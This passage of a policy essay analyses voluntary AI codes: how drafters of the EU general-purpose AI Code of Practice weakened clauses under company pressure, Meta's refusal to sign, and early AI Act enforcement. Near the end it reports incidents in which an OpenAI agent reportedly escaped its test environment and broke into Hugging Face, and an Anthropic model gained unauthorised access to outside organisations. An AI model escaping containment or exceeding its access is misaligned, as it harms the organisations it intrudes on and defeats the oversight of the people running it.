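Only these four levels matter. A code at level 5, for example, would have the same signatories as a code at level 6 but require less of them.

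Without a law, the best code has a strictness of 6, and the largest firm doesn't sign it. A convenor who insists on firm A's signature has to lower the strictness to 3, which reduces the total from 360 to 300.

The law changes which code is best because a firm that refuses to sign still has to meet level 4. Raising the code from 6 to 8 makes firm B refuse. Without the law, B drops from 6 to zero, a loss of 150 points, while the stricter terms for C and D add only 70. With the law, B drops only to 4, a loss of 50 points, which is less than the 70 gained from C and D. The best code is therefore stricter than it would be without the law, and it covers 35 per cent of the market.

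A real convenor doesn't know the firms' limits, and the firms have reason to misstate them. Suppose B would accept 6 but claims its limit is 4. With no law, the convenor's best choice now appears to be a code at 3 that everyone signs, so B has halved the code's strictness by bluffing. Under the law the bluff gains B nothing, because the best code is still 8. But firm C could lower the code to 6 by claiming that as its limit.

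The example simplifies several things. A real code has many clauses, and no single number measures its strictness. Market share is a poor guide to harm if the smallest firm builds the most dangerous product. The example also fixes each firm's limit, although a real firm might lower its limit once it knew that its largest rival was staying out. The legal minimum in the example is exact, while the AI Act tells companies to "assess and mitigate" certain risks and leaves the method open. Authors, journalists and civil liberties groups have no market share, so the example gives their refusal no weight.

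### How the EU's drafters worked

The drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose AI is a good test case because large companies talked of refusing to sign and the code was backed by a law. The AI Act's duties for model providers were due to apply from 2 August 2025, whether or not a company signed. The code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety chapter is only for the few whose models carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

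Participants in the American talks on facial recognition and drones wrote the text themselves. For the European code, the AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. No company could block a clause, but the code would have covered little if the main model providers had refused to sign.

Even a company that never meant to sign had a reason to ask for softer wording. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) explained that the finished code would probably heavily influence how the Commission interpreted the Act. The law firm also thought the first draft added obligations that were not in the Act.

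The European Commission published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in mid-November, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March. It had expected to publish the final text in May 2025, but the text appeared on 10 July.

In the second and third drafts, the chairs added notes explaining what they had changed and what kind of comment had prompted it. These notes are the best evidence of influence, but they usually refer only to "stakeholders" or "providers", and they don't show whether the chairs accepted a comment because it was right or because its sender might refuse to sign. The final text had no such notes, so readers must largely infer the reasons for the last round of changes.

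| Item | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Planned but mostly unwritten | Attached to many of the measures | Removed | None |
| Systemic risks that signatories must assess | Six | Five, with a second list to consider | Four, with a second list for "potential consideration" | Four that need special attention, and a duty to look for others |
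| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | Required unless the model is "similarly safe" to one on the market or derived from a safe one | Required, with an exemption for "similarly safe" models |
| Copyright checks on datasets from others | Reasonable checks before a contract | Assurances from the supplier, or tests on samples | Find out whether the crawlers obeyed opt-outs in one standard format | Main measures cover only web crawling |

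### Performance indicators

A performance indicator was evidence that a company had carried out a commitment. The chairs originally planned to attach several to each measure on a severe risk, so that a company would have to reduce the risk or show convincingly that it was extremely unlikely. One indicator in the second draft was that outside researchers would get access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. Another was the percentage of commitments for which a company's safety framework described a procedure, with a target of 100 per cent.

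The chairs removed all the indicators in March 2025 and told participants not to expect them in the final text. They said that some indicators could be gamed and that some participants had misread them as compulsory. They also said that one indicator, which counted the engineering hours spent on testing, did not suit the size and structure of many providers.

The gaming objection works well against the 100 per cent target, since a company could meet it with one bland paragraph per commitment. It is much weaker against the 30-day deadline, which anyone could check. The third draft kept the research programme but dropped that deadline. It also shortened the time that researchers might have to wait before publishing their findings, from 60 days to at most 30.

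The chairs said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" to make up for the missing indicators, but many of the reports go to the AI Office. A numerical indicator would have let researchers and journalists judge a company's performance for themselves.

### The list of systemic risks

The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In December the chairs merged automated research into loss of human oversight, which left five. They also added a second list of risks that companies only had to consider, including privacy violations and infrastructure failures.

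In March the drafters moved discrimination off the compulsory list of risks. They also renamed the second list, from "additional risks for consideration" to "other types of risks for potential consideration". In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) report the criticism that the new wording put corporate interests above human rights. They say discrimination was demoted in the second draft, but that draft still listed it among the five risks that every signatory had to assess.

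There was a legal argument for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a recruitment tool can discriminate illegally with a much simpler model. But the definition also covers effects on fundamental rights that can spread widely. If thousands of products run on one biased model, the bias can reach far more people than a single recruitment tool would. The chairs had made roughly this point in December, when they warned that a model could transfer discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems.

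The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) lists four categories that need special attention under the final text: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to consider whether other risks, such as major accidents or harm to mental health, are systemic. The four categories therefore still rank above other risks in practice, although Torchio and Goodger welcome the final text for no longer ranking systemic risks. They want the AI Office to add discrimination at a future review.

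In a box in the second draft, the AI Office had suggested that parts of the list might belong in official guidelines instead, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, "beyond Signatories of the Code". A company could still have lobbied over the guidelines, but it could not have avoided that definition by refusing to sign the code.

### Outside evaluation

In November 2024 the chairs proposed that the AI Office or other independent experts test models with systemic risk before release. They also wanted companies to send the AI Office their safety reports before deciding to release a model.

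Providers objected that outside evaluation was a young field and that the rule could become a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which no model could go on sale until an evaluator had cleared it. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The chairs recorded both complaints in December, and most of their changes addressed the providers' objections. They limited outside assessment to companies that could not show that their model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or that lacked the expertise to assess the risk themselves. A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified evaluator could rely on its own tests if it explained why. A company could also reject an evaluator's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement. The report on the model was now due only on release.

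This is the clearest documented case of company influence because the chairs recorded the objection, the change and the link between them. They made the change before the February 2025 refusal threats that Torchio and Goodger cite, so companies may not have needed to threaten refusal. Avoiding a pre-approval regime is also defensible under the AI Act, which does not require a company to get permission before releasing a model.

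The third draft made outside assessment the default for every systemic risk a company identified, with exemptions. The main exemption was for a model "similarly safe" to one already on the market that had shown no serious flaws. The new model had to score no higher on tests of relevant abilities and risks, and could not have additional capabilities. A company would normally compare it with the company's own earlier models or with fully open-source ones, since the company had to know the older model's safety features in detail. The chairs also gave companies until November 2025 to find evaluators and let them reject any who would not protect trade secrets.

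A company's most capable model yet should fail the similarity test, while a cheaper, weaker version should pass. Torchio and Goodger suggest that outside assessment may become the norm because companies want each new release to stand out, which is plausible for flagship models. The weakness is that the company decides whether its own model qualifies for the exemption, and the AI Office receives the full report only on release, so it would learn of a wrong decision only once the public has the model.

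The final text still includes outside evaluation, although some participants had wanted it to be entirely voluntary. Evaluators must also get free access to the most capable versions of a model.

### Copyright

Unless the rightsholder has opted out, EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, a practice called text and data mining. Website owners often opt out through robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated crawlers should not visit. The AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law and respecting these opt-outs.

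Suppose a company gets news photographs from a data broker without the photographers' permission. Under the first draft, the company would have made reasonable checks before signing the contract, and the chairs encouraged it to ask how the broker had respected opt-outs. Under the second draft, it would have had to seek assurances about the photographs' copyright status and the broker's lawful access to them, and judge whether they were plausible. If the assurances fell short, it would have checked random samples from the dataset. Under the third draft, it would only have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the photographs had obeyed robots.txt. According to Torchio and Goodger, the final measures on copying and opt-outs apply only to web crawling, so a dataset acquired another way could fall outside them.

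Rightsholders therefore gained ground in December but had lost more than they gained by July. Other copyright promises weakened in March. Companies had been committed to publishing a summary of their copyright policy, but the chairs now only encouraged it. A promise to make "best efforts" to stop models from memorising and reproducing works became a promise to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of repeated infringement.

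Torchio and Goodger call the March changes significant concessions to model providers, which is a fair description of the result. But the chairs described the new section as a simpler and clearer version of the old one, and did not attribute the cut in dataset checks to company comments. Rightsholders also kept or won some protections. The third draft barred companies from getting around paywalls and, unlike the second draft, required even small companies to accept complaints. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, thought the provisions on complaints and opt-outs had got worse by the final version.

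### How much the threats explain

People on both sides thought companies had gained from the drafting. Andrews reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the code. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* described the final text as closer to Europe's "innovation and economic goals than where it began". Google still objected to possible departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

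The drafting notes record the effect of the companies' comments, but the effect of their threats not to sign is inferred from timing. Torchio and Goodger write that industry, particularly foreign companies, strongly opposed strict rules on copyright and risk and repeatedly said it did not intend to sign. Their source is a February 2025 news report about a senior Meta executive, published about a month before the third draft removed the performance indicators and cut the copyright checks. That timing is consistent with the threat having worked, but the chairs had a separate reason for dropping the indicators, and companies had been asking for lighter rules since the first draft.

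The US government's role is even harder to trace. Torchio and Goodger, citing a Bloomberg report from 25 April 2025, write that representatives of the administration backed the companies and tried to influence the discussions. The report's headline described pressure on Europe to "ditch" the rulebook, which goes well beyond a request for weaker clauses. By then the third draft was out and its comment period had closed, so the reported pressure probably doesn't explain the March cuts. It may have contributed to the changes made between March and July, when the drafters removed a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers and the requirement for companies to assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate. But providers had already complained about the paperwork for these assessments, and the chairs had trimmed the requirement in March and promised to streamline it further.

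Some clauses became stricter during drafting, which a simple story of companies threatening and drafters retreating doesn't explain. The second draft required companies to report serious incidents without undue delay and to keep the records for at least 12 months. The third set deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and extended record-keeping to 36 months. The chairs noted broad agreement that incident reporting was important. The first draft called only for security in proportion to the risk, but the third required protection good enough to stop well-resourced criminal groups and malicious insiders from stealing a model.

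In the four-firm example, a legal minimum lets the convenor write a stricter code and accept the loss of large firms. The Commission seems to have put more weight on broad participation than is justified in the example. One likely reason is that the AI Act's minimum is vague, so the AI Office has to judge each holdout's methods separately. Torchio and Goodger think the office has too few staff to enforce the Act effectively, which makes every extra holdout a significant burden.

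The companies may also have doubted that the law would take effect on time. In late May 2025 a news report alleged that the Commission was considering pausing the Act's implementation. Torchio and Goodger write that the Commission had considered this only if problems arose with technical standards. In the example, removing the law lowers the best code from 8 to 6, so a credible rumour of delay helps any company that wants softer terms. The Commission refused to postpone the rules.

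A convenor can also make signing more attractive without changing the text. After the code came out, the AI Office announced a one-year grace period for signatories and a more lenient approach to fines. Most of the large Western providers then signed, though Meta refused.

### Refusals by those with nothing to sign

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, quit the talks before the text was finished, in protest that the draft did too little to protect access to reliable news and information. Its exit did not change the code's coverage, but the chairs lost an informed critic.

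The drafts support its complaint. The November 2024 draft explicitly included large-scale disinformation and "loss of trust in the media" in the risk of "persuasion and manipulation". The December version dropped both and concentrated on large-scale manipulation campaigns, such as interference in elections. A chatbot that regularly attributes false stories to real newspapers might have counted under the November wording, but would be hard to describe as a manipulation campaign. The final text still has no separate category for news among its four priority risks, so the walkout does not appear to have won the change the organisation wanted.

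The withdrawal also did not leave one side unrepresented, as the consumer groups' walkout had in the facial recognition talks. Hundreds of others were still taking part, and the chairs had promised only to consult them, so the Commission could still truthfully say that the code came from wide consultation, but not that press-freedom groups supported it.

Organisations representing rightsholders stayed to comment on the drafts and then rejected the final text. Torchio and Goodger report that rightsholders and civil society groups thought it compromised transparency and citizens' rights and gave providers too much freedom to decide how to comply. Rightsholders could still go to court, because the third draft left copyright law and its enforcement unaffected. An author or a record company could sue a signatory that had followed every copyright measure in the code.

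Future refusals by rightsholders could matter more. Under the third draft, companies had to obey robots.txt and make best efforts to respect other machine-readable opt-outs, but only if those came from an industry-wide standard or from an inclusive process in which AI companies and rightsholders generally agreed on them. A rightsholders' group that refused to join that process could leave its own members with little more than robots.txt. An AI company could have the same effect by refusing to agree to other formats.

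Public-interest groups were also divided on copyright. In the European AI Office's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, accepted that companies should respect opt-outs when they train new models. It did not want them to have to remove works from models they had already trained, which it considered technically impossible. It also asked for safeguards for users' freedom of expression if companies automatically blocked outputs that might infringe copyright. A chapter strict enough to satisfy the rightsholders might have lost COMMUNIA's support.

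### Who got to see the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory, an NGO that investigates lobbying in Brussels, reported in April 2025 that industry had privileged access through meetings with the Commission and dedicated workshops. The chairs openly listed the workshops in the second and third drafts as part of the process, alongside working groups open to other participants.

The chairs' defence was that everyone had a way to be heard. They cited 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, and said they were trying to make the process as "transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". IEU Monitoring (2024) carried an announcement that a "balanced set of stakeholders" would speak at the meetings on the first draft and that all participants could put questions to the chairs. The chairs also stressed that the AI Office had chosen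 them partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests.

These replies answer the charge of exclusion better than the charge of unequal access. There was a practical case for separate workshops, because the providers would have to carry out the measures and knew things about their models that nobody else did. But a company in a workshop can hear the drafters' reaction and adjust its argument, which a survey respondent cannot do. The two-week deadline for comments on the 36-page first draft probably widened the gap, because a company with a legal department could meet it more easily than a small charity.

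Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the working groups described a distinct lack of transparency from the Commission starting around the third draft, though the experts had no such complaint about the early months. Torchio and Goodger still conclude that the Commission ran a mostly inclusive process, and they recommend formal rules for drafting future codes.

After the code was published, Benifei and four other members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. They asked why it had not consulted Parliament on the final draft when "most providers reportedly received the full text". According to the Commission, the chairs had presented to a parliamentary working group on 11 December 2024, so the complaint concerned the last stage rather than the whole process. Andrews reports that Commission Vice-President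 Henna Virkkunen defended the outcome in general terms: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs."

The lawmakers' claim about the providers is secondhand. If it is correct, the Commission may have shown companies the text to find out whether they would sign, which is reasonable for a convenor to want to know. Showing them the text would also have given them a last chance to object to particular clauses before journalists, rightsholders and most of Parliament could read it.

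## Refusing a code that has a law behind it: Meta, xAI and the EU's AI code

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the EU published its code for general-purpose AI, Meta announced that it would not sign. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, signed one of the code's three chapters. Both companies must still obey the AI Act, but Meta gave up the easiest way to prove compliance, and xAI gave up part of it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on models.

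### Who signed which chapter

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code's three separately authored chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a form for recording the facts about a model that the AI Act requires its provider to document. The Copyright chapter offers a way to meet the duty to have a copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter, which only the makers of the most advanced models need, sets out practices for managing systemic risks.

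A company signs by emailing a form to the AI Office. It may leave chapters out, join late or withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's answers on signing. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and signatories can then decide whether to sign the updated text.

On 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties began, 26 companies were listed as signatories. By September 2026 there were 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Six of the 21 are large American firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha are the best-known European developers. The others are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

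The list of signatories shrank because eight small firms, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, dropped off it, while AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined. Some of the eight may have learned that the code's duties didn't apply to them, since those duties fall on companies that provide a model, and many small firms build products on another company's model.

The main Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have not signed either, apparently without explaining why. They may object to the code, or it may offer them too little. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties on certain conditions, unless the model carries systemic risk. Several Chinese developers publish models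 for anyone to download, but even if exempt, they would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

The safety chapter has the best coverage. Among the companies competing to build the most capable models, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed it, while Meta and the Chinese developers have not. The copyright and transparency chapters also lack xAI's signature.

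### Meta's two reasons

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the refusal in a LinkedIn post. He objected that the code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). Meta had complained before that the Commission's work on general-purpose AI stifled innovation (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

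Kaplan did not name the measures he had in mind, but one commitment in the code's safety chapter is a candidate. For the most advanced models, the Act requires companies to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes what signatories promise under that commitment. They must decide who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture", which the Act does not mention.

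Meta was right that the code contains things the Act does not. The European Commission replies that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet the ones they already have. That is a reasonable description of the commitment on responsibilities. If a company must reduce the risk that its model helps someone make a weapon, somebody there has to be in charge of doing so, and asking who seems a fair way to check. But other ways of organising a company would work equally well, and the Commission will check companies that sign mainly against the code, including the measures that the Act doesn't mention.

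Meta could have signed part of the code, as xAI did, if it objected only to some of the measures. The transparency chapter is largely a form for recording information that the Act requires anyway. Meta rejected that chapter too, which suggests it objected to the whole approach or wanted to make a public point.

Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty still looks fairly well founded. The report on risk responsibilities, which interprets a single commitment, appeared in October 2026, fifteen months after the code. It concentrates on the clause about defining responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here". Signatories had by then been working under that clause for over a year. Signing also provides certainty only in dealings with the Commission, because authors can still sue a signatory.

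But refusing to sign the code doesn't make a company's position any more certain. The Act is vaguer than the code, and a company that doesn't sign has to guess which other methods the AI Office will accept. The Commission's guidelines, which clear up some of this uncertainty, are dated the same day as Kaplan's post. Google also had legal worries about the code but signed it.

Timing may explain Meta's refusal better than either of Kaplan's reasons. In July 2025 the Commission could not fine anyone for another year, and companies had until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. The code has no deadline for signing. Meta could therefore refuse with little risk, see how the AI Office treated the signatories, and sign later if staying out proved a disadvantage.

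### How the Commission treats a company that stays out

The Commission's guidelines set out the consequences of signing and of refusing. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the code. The Commission will then focus on whether the provider is keeping to the code, and it says signatories will benefit from "increased trust". The advantage applies chapter by chapter, so xAI can point to the code when the AI Office asks about safety but not about copyright.

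A provider that hasn't signed the code has to show by "other adequate means" that it complies with the law, and report its measures to the AI Office. It should also explain why those measures are enough. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the code.

The Commission also warns that holdouts may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, throughout the life of each model. It says this is because the AI Office will know less about how they work. This is plausible, since a signatory will already have described its methods in a format the AI Office knows. Each request takes up lawyers' and engineers' time, and the company cannot simply ignore it.

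If the Commission fines a company, it may treat commitments carried out under the code as a mitigating factor. It does not guarantee a reduction or say how large one might be. A signature alone would not be enough, because the guidelines refer to commitments that the company has "implemented".

The Commission can also give the code "general validity" in the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure used to carry out a law. The guidelines don't define that phrase, but general validity probably would not make the code compulsory for companies that refuse to sign. The Act also let the Commission write common rules if no code was ready by 2 August 2025. The guidelines describe those rules as applying to all providers, but don't describe general validity that way. In September 2026 the Commission was still calling the code a voluntary tool.

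The code is also meant to be temporary. The Commission expects European technical standards to replace it, and a company that meets those standards will be presumed to comply with the law. Following the code does not create that presumption, so a signatory that has done everything in it might still have to answer the AI Office's doubts. That should not be hard, since the AI Office and the national governments have already judged the code adequate. A company that refuses to sign because it dislikes the code can wait for the standards or try to influence them.

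### A full signatory, xAI and Meta compared

The table assumes that each company offers a model advanced enough for the safety duties to apply.

| Duty under the AI Act | Full signatory, such as Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it | Can use the code's form | Uses its own method and explains why it is adequate | Same as xAI |
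| Have a copyright policy | Can rely on the copyright chapter | Writes its own policy and explains why it is adequate | Same as xAI |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Uses the Commission's template | Uses the same template | Uses the same template |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Can rely on the safety chapter | Can rely on the safety chapter | Uses its own methods and explains why they are adequate |
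| Answer formal requests for information | Must answer | Must answer, and may get more about documentation and copyright | Must answer, and may get more on every subject |
| Pay a fine for a breach | Keeping to the code may reduce it | Keeping to the code may reduce it, probably only for safety breaches | No reduction for keeping to the code |

The duty to summarise training data is the same for everyone because the Commission wrote a separate template for it, outside the code.

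The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €150 billion could have to pay up to €4.5 billion. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so a developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 per cent of it. A small holdout thus risks a larger share of its turnover than Meta does, although the Commission has to consider the circumstances of each case and would be unlikely to fine a small firm so heavily.

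### Measured against the text it refused

A holdout that follows the Commission's suggestion of a gap analysis has to compare its own measures with the code it rejected. Suppose Meta made its product teams responsible for the risks of their own models and had no separate group to check their work. The Act has no rule against that, but in the gap analysis Meta would have to record that it lacks the assurance role in the code and argue that its own arrangement works just as well. The analysis would give the regulator a list of Meta's departures from the code.

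The best argument that the code is less voluntary than it looks is the AI Office's role in it. The Office convened the drafting, enforces the Act, and tells companies that refuse the code to explain themselves by reference to it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, goes further. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he wrote in December 2026 that the Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The guidelines instead require companies that haven't signed to comply with the *Act* another way. If Mätzler's wording reflects what the Office expects, the measures that Meta thought went beyond the Act now apply to Meta too.

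The Commission's report on risk responsibilities also treats the code as something close to law. It interprets the code using the methods lawyers use for EU legislation, looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the related law and the code's purpose, and it draws on general principles of EU law such as proportionality. This is a sensible way to read an unclear text.

The AI Act lets companies show compliance by adequate means other than the code, and the AI Office can't take that option away. Nobody can fine Meta for declining to sign. A company could also submit a different kind of explanation from the gap analysis, which the guidelines mention only as an example. The AI Office needs a standard for judging whether a company has done enough about a risk, and without the code it would have to invent one case by case, which would be worse for companies that want predictability. The Digital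 Services Act is harsher in one respect, since its preamble lets the Commission hold an unexplained refusal to join a code against a platform. Under the AI Act guidelines, a company has to explain how it complies, but not why it refused.

The reply is correct on the law, but its practical value depends on the duty. For a duty as loose as "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, the code is the most detailed account available of what the regulator considers adequate, so a cautious legal department will copy most of it whether or not the company signs. For a clear duty, such as publishing a summary of the training data, the code makes no difference. The important test will be whether the AI Office accepts, or a court makes it accept, an alternative that is plainly less demanding than the code on some point.

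Threatening not to sign also has less force if the regulator uses the code to interpret the Act. In the earlier example of four firms, a firm that refused the code had to meet only a legal minimum well below it. Interpreting the Act this way would move that minimum closer to the code.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the AI Office was likely to start with safety and security.

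By then the signatories had set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Meta, as a non-signatory, presumably has no seat. If so, it has no say in how the taskforce interprets unclear measures, although those interpretations may affect how the AI Office judges Meta.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two days later that they had gone to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the questions concerned how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. She said not every developer received a request because the Commission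 had already been in close contact with some.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the training data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it was among them. Only 21 companies had signed the copyright chapter by September, so at least ten of the copyright requests must have gone to companies outside it, unless the published list was badly out of date. Some non-signatories have therefore almost certainly received formal questions. But the Commission selected these companies because they had failed to publish or to reply, so the requests are not evidence that it pursues companies for refusing the code.

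The companies that attracted the most public attention, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the whole code. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

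Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. In September, before the Euronews report, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

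This does not contradict the guidelines, in which the Commission never promised to leave signatories alone. It suggests that a serious incident matters more to the AI Office than a missing signature. The AI Office also has few people for the work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that signed an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. If it does, a small holdout may never receive the extra questions that the guidelines mention, while Meta might.

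Fining Meta would also be politically difficult. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The Commission might therefore want a very strong case before fining an American company that had openly refused the code, and a weak gap analysis is a less obvious wrong than a company being hacked.

### Meta brings Muse to the EU

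Meta's refusal has not kept it out of the European market. On 7 December 2026 it launched Muse across the EU. Muse is an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026). According to Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026), it runs on Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and adults can use it on phones, on the web and in WhatsApp.

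The Commission had promised to work closely with signatories so that their models would reach the EU without delay. Meta, which refused to sign, launched Muse in the EU three months after its US launch. Most of that wait must have had causes other than the refusal or the AI Act, because Meta launched Muse in the UK, which is not subject to the Act, only two weeks before it did so in the EU.

The launch of Muse Spark matters more for Meta's legal position. Meta has until August 2027 to bring its older Llama models into compliance if they were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Muse Spark is too new for that extension, so Meta needs documentation, a copyright policy and a training data summary for it now. The safety duties also apply if the model carries systemic risk, which is likely for one meant to compete with the leading models. Because Meta hasn't signed the code, it has to find its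 own way to persuade the AI Office that it meets each of these requirements.

The AI Office will also be responsible for the agent itself. National authorities enforce the Act's rules for most AI products, but the AI Office does so when the same company provides both the product and the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. It can therefore learn about Muse from people who work with it, whatever Meta puts in its own reports.

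### The code on labelling AI-generated content

The Act's rules on labelling also took effect on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally label it, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect. A second voluntary code explains how to meet the rules on AI-generated content. The Commission's first list of signatories to this code had more than 180 names, over eight times as many as have signed the whole code for general-purpose AI.

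This does not mean that the labelling code is more popular with the companies that matter most. The other code is only for developers of general-purpose models, while many organisations produce or publish AI-generated content. A hundred small publishers could sign the labelling code and account for less of that content than one company with a popular image generator.

Refusing to sign the labelling code probably does a company less harm. If an image generator adds a detectable mark to every picture, a regulator can check by downloading a few, so the company hardly needs a code to prove it. No such test can show whether a company has a sound process for deciding that its model is safe to release, which is why the AI Office wants companies that refuse the other code to explain so much.

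The labelling code is most useful where the rules are vague. A company need not tell users that a chatbot is AI when this is "obvious", a term that Desara Dushi, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares "leaves space for interpretation". Signatories and holdouts may both misjudge it, but signatories at least have a common text to point to. National authorities in 27 countries share enforcement of these rules with the AI Office, so a company that works out its own reading may have to defend it to several of them.

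Muse has to follow the labelling rules too. Products already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Muse reached the EU five days after that deadline, so Meta had no transition period for it.

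## Refusing a pledge that has no law behind it

Fourteen months after Meta refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted a safety pledge for American AI companies. Six companies signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended, but neither company signed. Meta still has to satisfy the AI Act in some other way, but Microsoft and Amazon don't have to explain their decision to anyone and risk only bad publicity, because no statute backs the pledge.

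### How an invitation can hide a refusal

A company risks little by signing such a pledge. It makes a public promise, which the FTC might treat as deceptive if the company broke it, and in return it appears beside a president or a minister. Refusing also carries little risk, so an invited company will usually sign unless the terms would be expensive to meet or it wants to make a political point.

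The convenor of a pledge often has more to lose than a company that refuses to sign. A pledge is little more than promises and a list of names, so a famous company's public refusal can become the main news story. NTIA could not prevent that in its facial recognition talks, because the meetings were open and everyone could see who left. By contrast, a pledge's convenor can ask companies privately whether they would sign and invite only the ones that will agree.

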